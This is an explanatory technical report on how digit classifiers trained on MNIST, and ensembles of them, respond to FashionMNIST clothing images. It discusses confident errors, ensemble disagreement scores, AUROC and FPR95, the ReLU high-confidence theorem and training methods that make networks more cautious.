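# Digit classifiers tested on clothing images: confident errors and the limits of ensemble disagreement

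## The datasets, the classifier and how unfamiliar inputs are scored

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A handwritten-digit classifier returns a digit from 0 to 9 for any image of the right size, even if the image doesn't show a digit. An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A photograph of a sandal, for example, is OOD for a digit classifier. No digit is the right label for it, so the most useful output would be a signal that the image is unfamiliar.

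Neural networks, the usual image classifiers, often give no such signal and label the sandal as a digit with a probability close to 1. One common remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works as long as the networks make different mistakes, but sometimes they all choose the same wrong digit. MNIST and FashionMNIST are small public datasets, so studying the problem with them takes little compute.

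### Digits and clothing

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a 28 by 28 grid of pixels with values from 0 to 255, where 255 is ink. The digit fits in a 20 by 20 pixel box, and its centre of mass is at the centre of the grid.

MNIST's digits came from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) trace NIST's training set to about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test set to 500 high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read. LeCun and colleagues mixed digits from the two groups so that MNIST's training and test digits would resemble each other, but kept the writers of the two sets separate. The MNIST test digits are therefore in-distribution almost by construction. They are also easy, and the networks that make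 errors on clothing are very good at classifying digits. A small convolutional network that Yadav and Bottou trained misread about 0.8% of the test digits.

FashionMNIST is a later dataset in the same format as MNIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built it from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs. It has 70,000 images, also split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 7,000 in each of ten classes: T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. This report calls them all clothing for convenience, although they include bags. Xiao and colleagues trimmed each photograph, shrank its longest edge to 28 pixels, sharpened it, padded the short side, inverted the brightness and converted the result to greyscale. The inversion turns the light studio background into values near 0, as in MNIST.

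FashionMNIST was designed as a harder replacement for MNIST that researchers could swap in by changing a single web address. Because the formats match, a network trained on MNIST also accepts FashionMNIST images without resizing or colour conversion, so an experimenter can test how it responds to clothing. Any digit it gives is wrong, so there are no borderline cases. Letters make a less clear test, because a capital I looks much like a 1.

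FashionMNIST numbers its classes from 0 to 9, and bags happen to be class 8, but a digit classifier that labels a bag "8" is still wrong, because its 8 means the numeral. The clothing and digit images share a format but differ in layout, and therefore in pixel statistics. A garment reaches the edge of the grid along its longer side, while a digit leaves a blank margin.

### Logits, softmax and the forced choice

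The last layer of a digit classifier produces ten numbers, one for each digit. These class scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With z(k) for the logit of digit k, the probability of that digit is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(9))]

Softmax exponentiates each of the ten scores, which makes them all positive, then divides each by their total so that the results sum to one. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so if the probability of a 3 falls, the combined probability of the other digits must rise by the same amount. The least confident output possible is 0.10 for each digit.

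Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for 8 is 6.8 and the other nine are 0, softmax gives 8 a probability of 0.99. Lowering all ten logits by 20 leaves that probability unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division. So even if logits far below zero for every class meant that the input resembled no digit, the probabilities would not show it. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a small lead is also enough for a high probability. When the other nine logits are equal, a lead of 2 gives 0.45, a lead of 4 gives 0.86, and a lead of 6.8 gives 0.99.

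Softmax confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities. The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects any input whose softmax confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this method as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, while warning that the probability alone is a poor guide to confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to surpass.

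### Deep ensembles and what their proponents expect

A deep ensemble is several networks, called members, trained separately on the same task. Most later work follows the recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The recipe uses five members by default, each starting from its own random weights and going through the whole training set in its own random order. At test time, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities.

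They also tried bagging, an older method that trains each member on its own random resample of the data, and found that it made results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and neural networks do better with more data. The members of the usual deep ensemble therefore train on the same images and, in most experiments, have the same architecture, so they differ only in their starting weights and in how the training data is shuffled.

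Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 interactive essay co-written by Lakshminarayanan, gives the plainest explanation of why averaging several networks' predictions can expose a sandal as unfamiliar. Its example is a digit classifier that calls a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence. The essay argues that training constrains a network's predictions on digits but generally not on other images, so different networks make "overconfident, but different, predictions" on unfamiliar images. If one network confidently predicts a 2, another a 7 and a third a 0, averaging their predictions leaves no digit with a high probability.

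This expectation is plausible, but members that are free to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs won't necessarily do so, especially as they have a lot in common besides their training images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues themselves wrote that it was not obvious when and why an ensemble of networks should give good uncertainty estimates. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) include a diagram of members' predictions scattering on unfamiliar inputs, but they label this as desired behaviour, to be aimed for through the choice of prior (the assumptions about the weights before training).

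Early evidence supported using ensembles to detect unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST and tested them on notMNIST, a set of letters in the MNIST format. As they added members, the averaged output became more uncertain on the letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles the digit 1. Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate deep ensembles as the "gold standard" among the methods they survey. The question for digit classifiers shown clothing is how often the expected rise in uncertainty fails to occur, and whether the ensemble's scores can reveal those failures.

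### Entropy, disagreement and three cases

Two scores do most of the work in this literature, and both start from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −[p(0) ln p(0) + p(1) ln p(1) + … + p(9) ln p(9)]

With natural logarithms, H ranges from 0, when one digit has all the probability, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten digits are equally likely.

Let the ensemble have M members with outputs p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It measures total uncertainty about the label. Disagreement, which the technical papers call mutual information, is what remains after one subtracts the average entropy of the members:

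disagreement = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives a helpful reading of the formula. Pick a member at random; disagreement is how much the identity of that member tells you about the predicted label. If all members output the same probabilities, knowing which one you picked tells you nothing and the score is zero. It can never exceed ln M, which for five members is about 1.61. (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement slightly differently, as the summed divergence of each member from the average. Divide their sum by M and the two definitions coincide.)

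As an example, suppose five ensemble members classify one image of a shirt. When a member assigns 0.99 to one digit, we assume the other nine digits share the remaining 0.01 equally, so the entropy of that member's prediction is about 0.08.

| Output of the five members | Softmax confidence of the average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All put 0.99 on the digit 8 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
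| Each puts 0.99 on a different digit | 0.20 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| All put 0.10 on every digit | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

The middle row shows the case the proponents expect. Every member is overconfident but their average is not, and disagreement is close to its maximum. Even one member that predicts a different digit helps a good deal. If four members put 0.99 on 8 and the fifth puts 0.99 on 3, predictive entropy is about 0.57 and disagreement is about 0.49.

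When all five members assign 0.99 to 8, both scores are close to their minimum. This is a unanimous error, in which all members choose the same wrong label, and it is the failure discussed here. A neatly written 8 would produce the same five outputs and therefore the same confidence, entropy and disagreement, so no threshold on any of these numbers can separate the shirt from the digit. Telling them apart would require information other than the members' final probabilities.

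The uniform row also has zero disagreement, but here every member is undecided in the same way. A detector that used only disagreement would treat this shirt as familiar, while predictive entropy would flag it. Predictive entropy, however, cannot always distinguish members that are all undecided from members that confidently disagree. If ten members each put 0.99 on a different digit, their average is exactly uniform, so predictive entropy is 2.30, the same as if all ten had been undecided. Only the disagreement differs (2.22 against 0). *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes the same point with three classes.

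Researchers usually interpret disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and which more data could reduce. They interpret the average entropy of the members as aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. These interpretations suit digits better than shirts. In the uniform row, the formula counts all 2.30 as noise in the data, although the picture clearly shows a shirt and the problem is that none of the labels fits it. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data itself. Their caution is relevant here because zero disagreement on a shirt shows only that the members gave equal outputs, not that any of them identified the image.

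### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers need a summary number to compare detectors over thousands of images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists the two standard ones among the usual measures for images.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

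A made-up example with twenty digit images and five clothing images shows how the scoring works. The detector treats images with lower softmax confidence as more unfamiliar. Ten digits have a confidence of 0.999, nine have 0.997, and one smudged digit has 0.70. The clothing images have confidences of 0.60, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.998.

AUROC is the fraction of clothing-digit pairs in which the clothing image has the lower confidence. Five clothing images and 20 digits make 100 pairs. The clothing image at 0.60 is below all 20 digits, those at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 are each below 19, and the one at 0.998 is below 10. The total is 87, so AUROC is 0.87. A threshold of 0.997 accepts 19 of the 20 digits and one of the five clothing images, so FPR95 is 20%.

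Despite these respectable-looking results, the average confidence on the clothing images is 0.90, and four of the five have a confidence of 0.95 or more. A user who trusted any prediction above 0.9 would accept 80% of the clothing as digits. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If every digit had a confidence of 0.999 and every garment 0.99, AUROC would be a perfect 1 and FPR95 would be 0, but the network would still be 99% confident in the digit label it gave each garment.

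Such a detector can still be useful if someone first measures confidence on digits and sets the threshold at 0.997 rather than at a round number. But tuning the threshold does not make the probabilities themselves trustworthy.

The two measures can also rank methods differently, since FPR95 uses one threshold and AUROC uses all of them. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records, found that they mostly ranked methods alike, but it reports two detectors with similar AUROC, one of which was clearly better at the 95% threshold. Some papers, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), also define FPR95 differently. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then count false alarms on normal inputs. In the example above, that definition gives 50%, while the one used here gives 20%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

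The gap between good ranking and sensible probabilities also appears in real measurements. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and tested it on several kinds of image that were not MNIST digits. On handwritten characters from other alphabets (the Omniglot dataset), AUROC was 0.96 and mean confidence was 86%. On black-and-white versions of small colour photographs, the figures were 0.95 and 87%, and on pure Gaussian noise they were 0.90 and 91%. The notMNIST letters were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.85 and a mean confidence of 92%. Their paper appeared the year before FashionMNIST, so it has no results for clothing. If a later paper gives only an AUROC for clothing, readers still can't tell how confident the network was on those images.

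## What digit classifiers and their ensembles say about clothing

### One network trained on digits

For the blog post *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*, Dupont (2018) trained a simple convolutional network that read about 98% of the MNIST test digits correctly. He then converted a picture of a chicken to the format of the digits and gave it to the network. The network labelled it a 5 with a probability of 99.9%, higher than it gave many genuine 5s.

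Because a single chicken image could be a fluke, Dupont repeated the test with 10,000 FashionMNIST images. Softmax confidence was above 99% on 63.4% of them, above 95% on 74.3% and above 75% on 88.9%. These shares put the mean confidence between about 85%, if every image had the lowest confidence its band allows, and about 96%, if every image had the highest. Hendrycks and Gimpel, using a different kind of network, found means of 86% to 92% on letters, photographs and noise, which fall in the same range.

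Suppose a user mixes the 10,000 garment images with the 10,000 MNIST test digits and accepts every label with a confidence above 99%. They accept labels for 6,340 garments, all of them wrong. At most about 9,800 digits can be both accepted and correctly classified, so at best about 61% of the accepted labels are right. The same network is right about 98% of the time on digits alone, even with no threshold.

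Dupont loosely calls the chicken and the garments "natural" adversarial examples. An adversarial example is usually an image that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it with high confidence, but nobody had altered the clothing to fool the network.

Dupont tested 10,000 images, so the percentages are accurate to about one point for his network. But he trained only one network, and another with different starting weights might have given quite different figures. He also doesn't report which digits the network assigned to the garments. The post therefore shows that one ordinary network can be badly overconfident about most clothing, but not whether several such networks would make the same mistakes.

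### Ensembles trained on digits

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' early evidence in favour of ensembles came from a similar setting, a test on notMNIST letters. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 200 units each on the standard MNIST training images, and plotted predictive entropy for ensembles of different sizes. They compared the ensembles with MC dropout, a method that needs less computation and gets many predictions out of one network by switching off a random selection of its units each time. As the number of predictions grew, entropy on the letters rose much faster for the ensembles. MC dropout still left a cluster of letters with an entropy near zero, where its averaged output gave one digit almost all the probability.

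They also mixed the letters with the MNIST test digits, counted every letter as an error, and measured accuracy among the predictions above each confidence threshold. This is the calculation made above for Dupont's network. MC dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and the ensembles did much better. The paper gives these results as graphs, without an AUROC or a count of confident errors.

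The ensemble's members agreed closely on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like a handwritten 1, so disagreement didn't flag these images as unfamiliar. The paper doesn't list each member's label for them, though 1 is the most likely. A person might make the same mistake, so agreement on an I is weak evidence of a fault in the method, and agreement on a handbag would be stronger evidence.

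In the *OpenOOD* benchmark, the broadest comparison for clothing, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran 35 methods from several related fields with common code and settings. When the training data was MNIST, every method used LeNet, a small convolutional network. They sorted the unfamiliar images into a "near" group, notMNIST and FashionMNIST, whose background style is similar to MNIST's, and a "far" group of photographs of objects and scenes, and close-ups of textures. In a separate test, they trained on six of the ten digits, used the other four as the unfamiliar images, and averaged the results over five choices of the six.

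| AUROC with training on digits | Letters and clothing | Photographs and textures | Four held-out digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, one network | 0.915 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| Largest logit, one network | 0.925 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| MC dropout | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Distance from class averages (Mahalanobis) | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.898 |

The deep ensemble beats a single network on letters and clothing. The single network's AUROC of 0.915 means that it puts 8.5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.9% for the ensemble. MC dropout does not improve on plain softmax confidence, which fits the pattern in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' histograms. The largest logit retains information about the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards, but it gains only one point on letters and clothing. The Mahalanobis method measures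 how far the network's internal features for an image lie from the average features of each class. It needs only one network and outperforms the ensemble on letters and clothing, but it does worst on the held-out digits. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so gaps of a point or so may be noise.

The first column averages results on two quite different datasets, letters and clothing. If they count equally, clothing must have an AUROC of at least 0.83 for softmax confidence and 0.92 for the ensemble, because no AUROC exceeds 1. The true figures are probably higher, because letters are the harder of the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an AUROC of 0.85 on the notMNIST letters. If LeNet did equally badly on letters, its AUROC on clothing would have to be 0.98 to produce the softmax average of 0.915.

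This estimate is rough because it uses a number from a different network. But if a single network already reaches 0.98 on clothing, the ensemble can add at most 0.02 there, and most of its gain must come from letters. The benchmark is good evidence that ensembles rank unfamiliar images better than single networks do, but weaker evidence that they help with clothing in particular.

### How high AUROC and confident errors coexist

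A network could easily give most garments a confidence above 99% and still reach an AUROC of 0.98 on clothing, because the softmax squeezes a wide range of logits into a narrow range of probabilities near 1. The two results here come from different networks.

Suppose the top logit exceeds the other nine, which are all equal, by 7 for every garment and by 12 for every digit. The softmax confidence is then 0.992 for the garments and 0.99994 for the digits. Both values look trustworthy, but the AUROC for separating digits from garments is 1 because every digit has higher confidence than every garment.

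Rescaling the logits can lower confidence without changing how well it separates digits from garments. Dividing them all by 4 reduces the leads to 1.75 for garments and 3 for digits. Confidence falls to 0.39 for the garments and 0.69 for the digits, but every digit still ranks above every garment, so AUROC is still 1. On real images the other nine logits differ, so rescaling can change the order a little. In OpenOOD, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, had an AUROC of 0.917 on letters and clothing, against 0.915 without it.

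AUROC therefore puts no limit on how many garments exceed 99%, but it does limit how many look more like digits than digits do. Take the median digit, the one with half the digits below it in confidence. A garment that scores above the median digit is in the wrong order with at least half of all digits. If a fraction f of the unfamiliar images score that high, at least f/2 of all pairs are in the wrong order, and so

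f ≤ 2 × (1 − AUROC)

For OpenOOD's even mix of letters and clothing, this gives at most 17% for the single network and 8% for the ensemble. Most unfamiliar images must have ranked below the typical digit, whatever their absolute confidence.

A threshold tuned on digits works only as far as the two groups stay apart. Dupont's own plot, in which he sorted digits and garments by confidence, shows considerable overlap, so for his network even a carefully chosen threshold would have let clothing through. (He got a much cleaner separation from a model of what digits look like.)

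### When a confident average proves agreement

None of these results for digit classifiers gives the rate of unanimous errors. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues show examples of high and low agreement but don't count them, and AUROC doesn't measure whether the members chose the same label. For some images, however, the confidence of the ensemble's average prediction can show whether they did.

If five members give the digit 8 an average probability of at least 0.9, their probabilities for 8 add up to at least 4.5. Any four of them contribute at most 4, so each member must give 8 a probability of at least 0.5. No other digit can have a higher probability than that, so all five members choose 8, barring an exact tie.

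For M members and an average of a, the smallest probability that any member can give the label is

1 − M × (1 − a)

If the average probability a that M members give a digit is at least 1 − 1/(2M), each member must give it at least 0.5, so they all agree. This threshold is 0.83 for three members, 0.9 for five, 0.95 for ten and 0.975 for twenty. With ten members, an average of 0.9 does not guarantee agreement, because nine could give the 8 a probability of 1 while the tenth gives it 0. The guarantee holds only if the ensemble averages probabilities. If it averages logits, one member with a huge logit could outweigh the rest.

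A high average probability also limits the disagreement score. If five members give the 8 an average probability of 0.9 or more, they disagree most when four give it a probability of 1 and the fifth splits its probability evenly between the 8 and one other digit. The disagreement score is then about 0.19, out of a possible 1.61. So when an ensemble is 90% confident about a sandal, its members all make the same error and its disagreement score is low, even if their probabilities differ.

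Five members can also agree with a lower average, as when each gives the 8 a probability of 0.6. The rate of unanimous errors is therefore at least the share of unfamiliar images with an average of 0.9 or more, and it may be much higher.

When members do disagree, one would like to know which digits they are divided between. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that disagreement splits exactly into one contribution for each class. For the digit k the contribution is the average, over the members, of

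p(k) × ln[p(k) / p̄(k)]

where p(k) is a member's probability for k and p̄(k) is the ensemble's average. In the earlier example, where four members give 0.99 to an 8 and the fifth gives 0.99 to a 3, the 3 contributes 0.31 of the disagreement, the 8 contributes 0.18, and the other digits contribute nothing.

Toure and Stephens developed the idea for medical decisions, where a split between two harmless diagnoses matters less than a split between a harmless and a dangerous one. Their score approximates each class's exact contribution as the variance of the members' probabilities for that class divided by twice their mean. They use the approximation because the exact contribution can stay small for classes with little average probability. For clothing, either version would show whether the members keep confusing the same few digits. Neither would detect a unanimous error, because every class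 contributes zero if all members output the same probabilities.

### Ensembles trained on clothing

The 0.9 rule requires published counts of confident predictions from ensembles of known size. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020) provide them in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, but for the reverse case. They trained their networks on FashionMNIST and tested them on MNIST digits, among other inputs, so clothing is in-distribution and digits are OOD.

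Each network had three hidden layers of 100 units and learned only eight of FashionMNIST's ten classes, from 48,000 images. The results table labels sneakers and trousers "edge cases". In the paper's parallel experiment with colour photographs, the edge cases are the two classes that Pearce and colleagues held out of training, so sneakers and trousers are evidently the two missing clothing classes. Their images come from the same source as the training images, but none of the eight labels is right for them.

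Pearce and colleagues wrote the paper to test a new kind of ensemble. In a plain ensemble, members start from different random weights and train without further constraint. Regularisation, a penalty on weights far from zero, is often added to reduce overfitting, but it also pushes all members towards similar solutions. Pearce and colleagues instead gave each member its own randomly drawn set of weights, called an anchor, and penalised it for moving away from them. The training images determine some weights regardless of the anchor. Other weights affect predictions only on unfamiliar images, and the penalty keeps these weights near each member's anchor. Members should therefore agree on familiar clothing and differ on other images.

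For each type of image, Pearce and colleagues counted the predictions with a probability of at least 90% and averaged the counts over five runs with new random seeds.

| Share of images with a confidence of at least 90% | One regularised network | Five plain members | Five regularised members | Five anchored members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing from the eight trained classes | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
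| Sneakers | 73.9% | 78.1% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Trousers | 42.9% | 38.0% | 26.9% | 32.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 14.3% | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| MNIST digits | 16.0% | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Random noise | 27.1% | 4.2% | 11.2% | 0.6% |

Each of these ensembles averages the softmax outputs of five members, so the 0.9 rule applies to the last three columns. All five plain members chose the same wrong label for at least 78.1% of sneakers, 38.0% of trousers, 30.1% of the photographs and 10.4% of the digits. The standard errors are 1.5 percentage points for sneakers, 3 for trousers and about 1 for the photographs and digits, so chance variation between repetitions doesn't explain these rates.

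The most striking case is sneakers, a class left out of training. The plain ensemble was confident about a larger share of sneakers than of images from the clothing classes it was trained on, and its mean predictive entropy was lower on sneakers (0.16 against 0.23). A detector that rejected predictions below 90% confidence would have rejected a larger share of the familiar clothing than of the sneakers. The eight trained classes included sandals and ankle boots, and the ensemble members presumably classified the sneakers as one or the other, although the paper doesn't report the labels.

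Pearce and colleagues designed the anchored ensemble to keep its members different, but it still made unanimous errors on at least 57.8% of sneakers, and its mean entropy was again slightly lower on sneakers than on familiar clothing. The anchors helped much more with images that look nothing like clothing. Compared with plain members, they reduced the share of confident predictions from 4.2% to 0.6% on noise and from 10.4% to 4.1% on digits.

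When all the networks are regularised, going from one to five more than halves the confident predictions on digits (16.0% to 7.2%) but removes only about a fifth of those on sneakers (73.9% to 58.9%) and on photographs (14.3% to 11.5%). Photographs look nothing like clothing, so resemblance to a familiar class can't be the only thing that limits the benefit of averaging. The plain ensemble does worse than the single network on sneakers and photographs, but this doesn't show that five networks are worse than one, because the single network is regularised and the plain ensemble's members aren't.

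The figure for digits is much smaller than the one for sneakers, but far higher than independent guesses would give. If each member picked one of the eight labels at random, all five would agree on one image in 4,096. The plain members agreed, with high confidence, on at least one digit in ten. But real members may favor some labels over others. If all five tended to call any odd image a bag, they would often agree without having found the same feature in it.

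None of these percentages applies to digit classifiers shown clothing. Pearce and colleagues' single network, trained on clothing, was at least 90% confident on 16.0% of digits. Dupont's digit classifier was that confident on between 74.3% and 88.9% of garments. Part of the gap may arise because clothing is harder to classify than digits. Pearce and colleagues' network reached 90% confidence on only 66.0% of the clothing it had been trained to recognise. The two networks also differ in architecture and training, so one can't tell how much of the gap is due to the direction of the test. Ensembles of digit classifiers can still fail in the same way, with members that started from different weights confidently agreeing on a wrong label for a substantial share of unfamiliar images.

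### Is the pair too easy?

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about uncertainty from testing digit classifiers on clothing. In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) name MNIST against FashionMNIST as an example of "simplistic benchmarking". They object that earlier tests use small datasets, and that the unfamiliar images come from a second dataset or from artificial damage such as blur, instead of from new classes within the same source.

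The complaint about a second dataset applies here. Digits have a blank margin and garments don't, so a rule that only checks for bright pixels at the edge should separate most of the images in the two sets without a neural network. Yang and colleagues report a similar criticism of early benchmarks, that a method can do well by picking up superficial differences between datasets. They add that methods already score so close to perfect on some benchmarks that further gains mean little.

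As a replacement, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz divided ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into familiar and unfamiliar classes. They used a trained network to compute the average internal features of each class, arranged the classes in a tree by similarity, and took 266 classes from each side of the first branching. All the photographs share a source, so differences of format or style can't reveal which classes are unfamiliar. But the first branching separates the least similar groups in the tree, so the split isn't designed to test close relatives such as sneakers and ankle boots.

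Ensembles of ordinary classifiers were still one of the two best options in that test. The other was a single network that takes several images at once and makes a prediction for each. So the objection is that success on an easy pair of datasets doesn't show which method will succeed elsewhere, not that the good results for ensembles disappear on harder data.

The OpenOOD results support this for one method. The Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC on letters and clothing of the methods in the table above, at 0.980. When the training data was CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and the unfamiliar images were similar photographs, its AUROC was 0.514, barely better than guessing. The deep ensemble's AUROC fell less, from 0.961 to 0.827. Someone who chose between the two methods by their MNIST results would therefore have picked the worse one for CIFAR-100.

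It is less clear whether new classes from the same source are always harder to detect. They were much harder for Pearce and colleagues' networks, where the plain ensemble gave confident labels to 78.1% of sneakers, compared with 10.4% of digits. OpenOOD's results seem to show the opposite, since softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.962 on held-out digits and only 0.915 on letters and clothing. But the letters may account for this difference. If the AUROC for clothing alone is near 0.98, as the rough estimate suggests, clothing is slightly easier to detect than an unseen digit, which is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' results.

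An easy pair of datasets is more useful for showing failure than for showing success. A high AUROC on clothing might reflect only the lack of a blank margin in those images, but a confident error is more serious when the unfamiliar image is so plainly different. A resemblance between garments and digits can't explain Dupont's result, and a digit ensemble that labels a coat with 99% confidence has failed to detect a difference that a count of bright pixels along the edge might have caught.

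## Why one network is confident about an image unlike its training data

Dupont's digit classifier was more than 99% confident about 63.4% of garments, although it was never trained on clothing. A theorem about ReLU networks, the most common kind of neural network, may partly explain this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if you multiply the values of almost any input by larger and larger numbers, the network's softmax confidence in some label approaches 1.

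### Confidence along a ray

An MNIST-sized image has 784 pixel values, which makes it a point in 784-dimensional space. The all-black image is the origin. Doubling every pixel value doubles the image's distance from the origin and leaves its direction unchanged, so the multiples of one image form a ray.

Each hidden unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given image, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern doesn't change, every layer just multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so the whole network reduces to one affine function (a linear function plus a constant):

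z(k) = v(k)·x + a(k)

Here z(k) is the logit of digit k, x is the list of pixel values, v(k) is a list of 784 slopes and a(k) is a constant. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that all the images sharing an on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and the slopes and constants change only between regions.

The number of regions is finite, because N hidden units have at most 2^N on-off patterns. Each region is also convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A ray therefore can't leave a region and come back later. After finitely many crossings it enters a last region and stays there, and from then on a single affine function gives all the logits. If α is the number that multiplies the image, the gap between the logits of digits k and r is

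z(k) − z(r) = α [v(k) − v(r)]·x + [a(k) − a(r)]

The first part grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. As α increases, the score of the digit with the steepest slope along the ray exceeds every other score by a margin that grows without limit, so that digit's softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that no region gives two classes identical slopes, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant however far the ray went. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. The proof also applies to networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, and max or average pooling.

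Suppose there are only two classes, their constants are equal, and an image in the last region has a logit gap of 0.5. Its softmax confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. At ten times the distance, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. If there are ten classes and the top one has the same lead over each of the others, confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.94 at ten times the distance and to 0.9996 at twenty times.

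Temperature scaling can't prevent high confidence far from the training data. Dividing all logits by 4 only means that an image must be about four times as far away to reach the same confidence. Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, avoid the problem because they build each logit from terms that shrink as the input moves away from the training examples. When an input is far from every training example, all the logits are close to zero and the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

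### How far away an image can be

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the origin, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the farthest image is all white, at a distance of √784, or 28. The average pixel value is about 0.13 in MNIST and 0.29 in FashionMNIST, with standard deviations of about 0.31 and 0.35. These figures put a typical digit about 9.4 from the origin and a typical garment about 12.7, only about 1.4 times as far.

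To find out how much distance is needed, Hein and colleagues generated noise images with random pixel values and scaled each one up until the network was 99.9% confident. For their digit classifier, the median scaling factor was only 1.5. Scaling pushes some pixels past the maximum value, so they also moved the images back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of them, which shows that valid images can also produce extremely confident predictions.

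But the noise was much brighter than clothing, with an average pixel value of about 0.5 before scaling. That puts it about 16 from the origin, farther than a typical garment. At least half of the noise images still had to be made brighter to reach 99.9% confidence, so distance from the origin alone poorly explains why the network is nearly certain about a coat.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) make a related objection in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Magnifying a training example is the obvious way to create an outlier on a two-dimensional plot, but it is an odd way to create one for images, and they ask whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar at all. A brighter 3 is still a 3, so high confidence in that label is not an error. The theorem also covers rays through images of coats and noise, where any confident label is wrong, but a coat in FashionMNIST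 isn't a magnified version of anything in MNIST.

### A plain network and one trained to be cautious

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on clothing images. They trained one LeNet on MNIST in the usual way, which they call "plain", and another with their own method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET).

In ACET, half the images in each training batch are noise, made from either random pixels or digits with their pixels shuffled. Hein and colleagues blur these images and stretch their contrast to the full range. An algorithm then takes 40 small steps to find a nearby version of each image that makes the network more confident, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. Training penalises the network's largest class probability on that version, and the penalty is smallest when every digit gets 0.10. The other half of each batch is real digits, on which training proceeds as usual,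 and no batch includes clothing.

| Images shown to the digit classifier | Plain: mean confidence | Plain: AUROC | Plain: FPR95 | ACET: mean confidence | ACET: AUROC | ACET: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 0.991 | – | – | 0.986 | – | – |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.654 | 0.972 | 12.1% | 0.239 | 0.998 | 0.3% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% | 0.752 | 0.912 | 31.3% |
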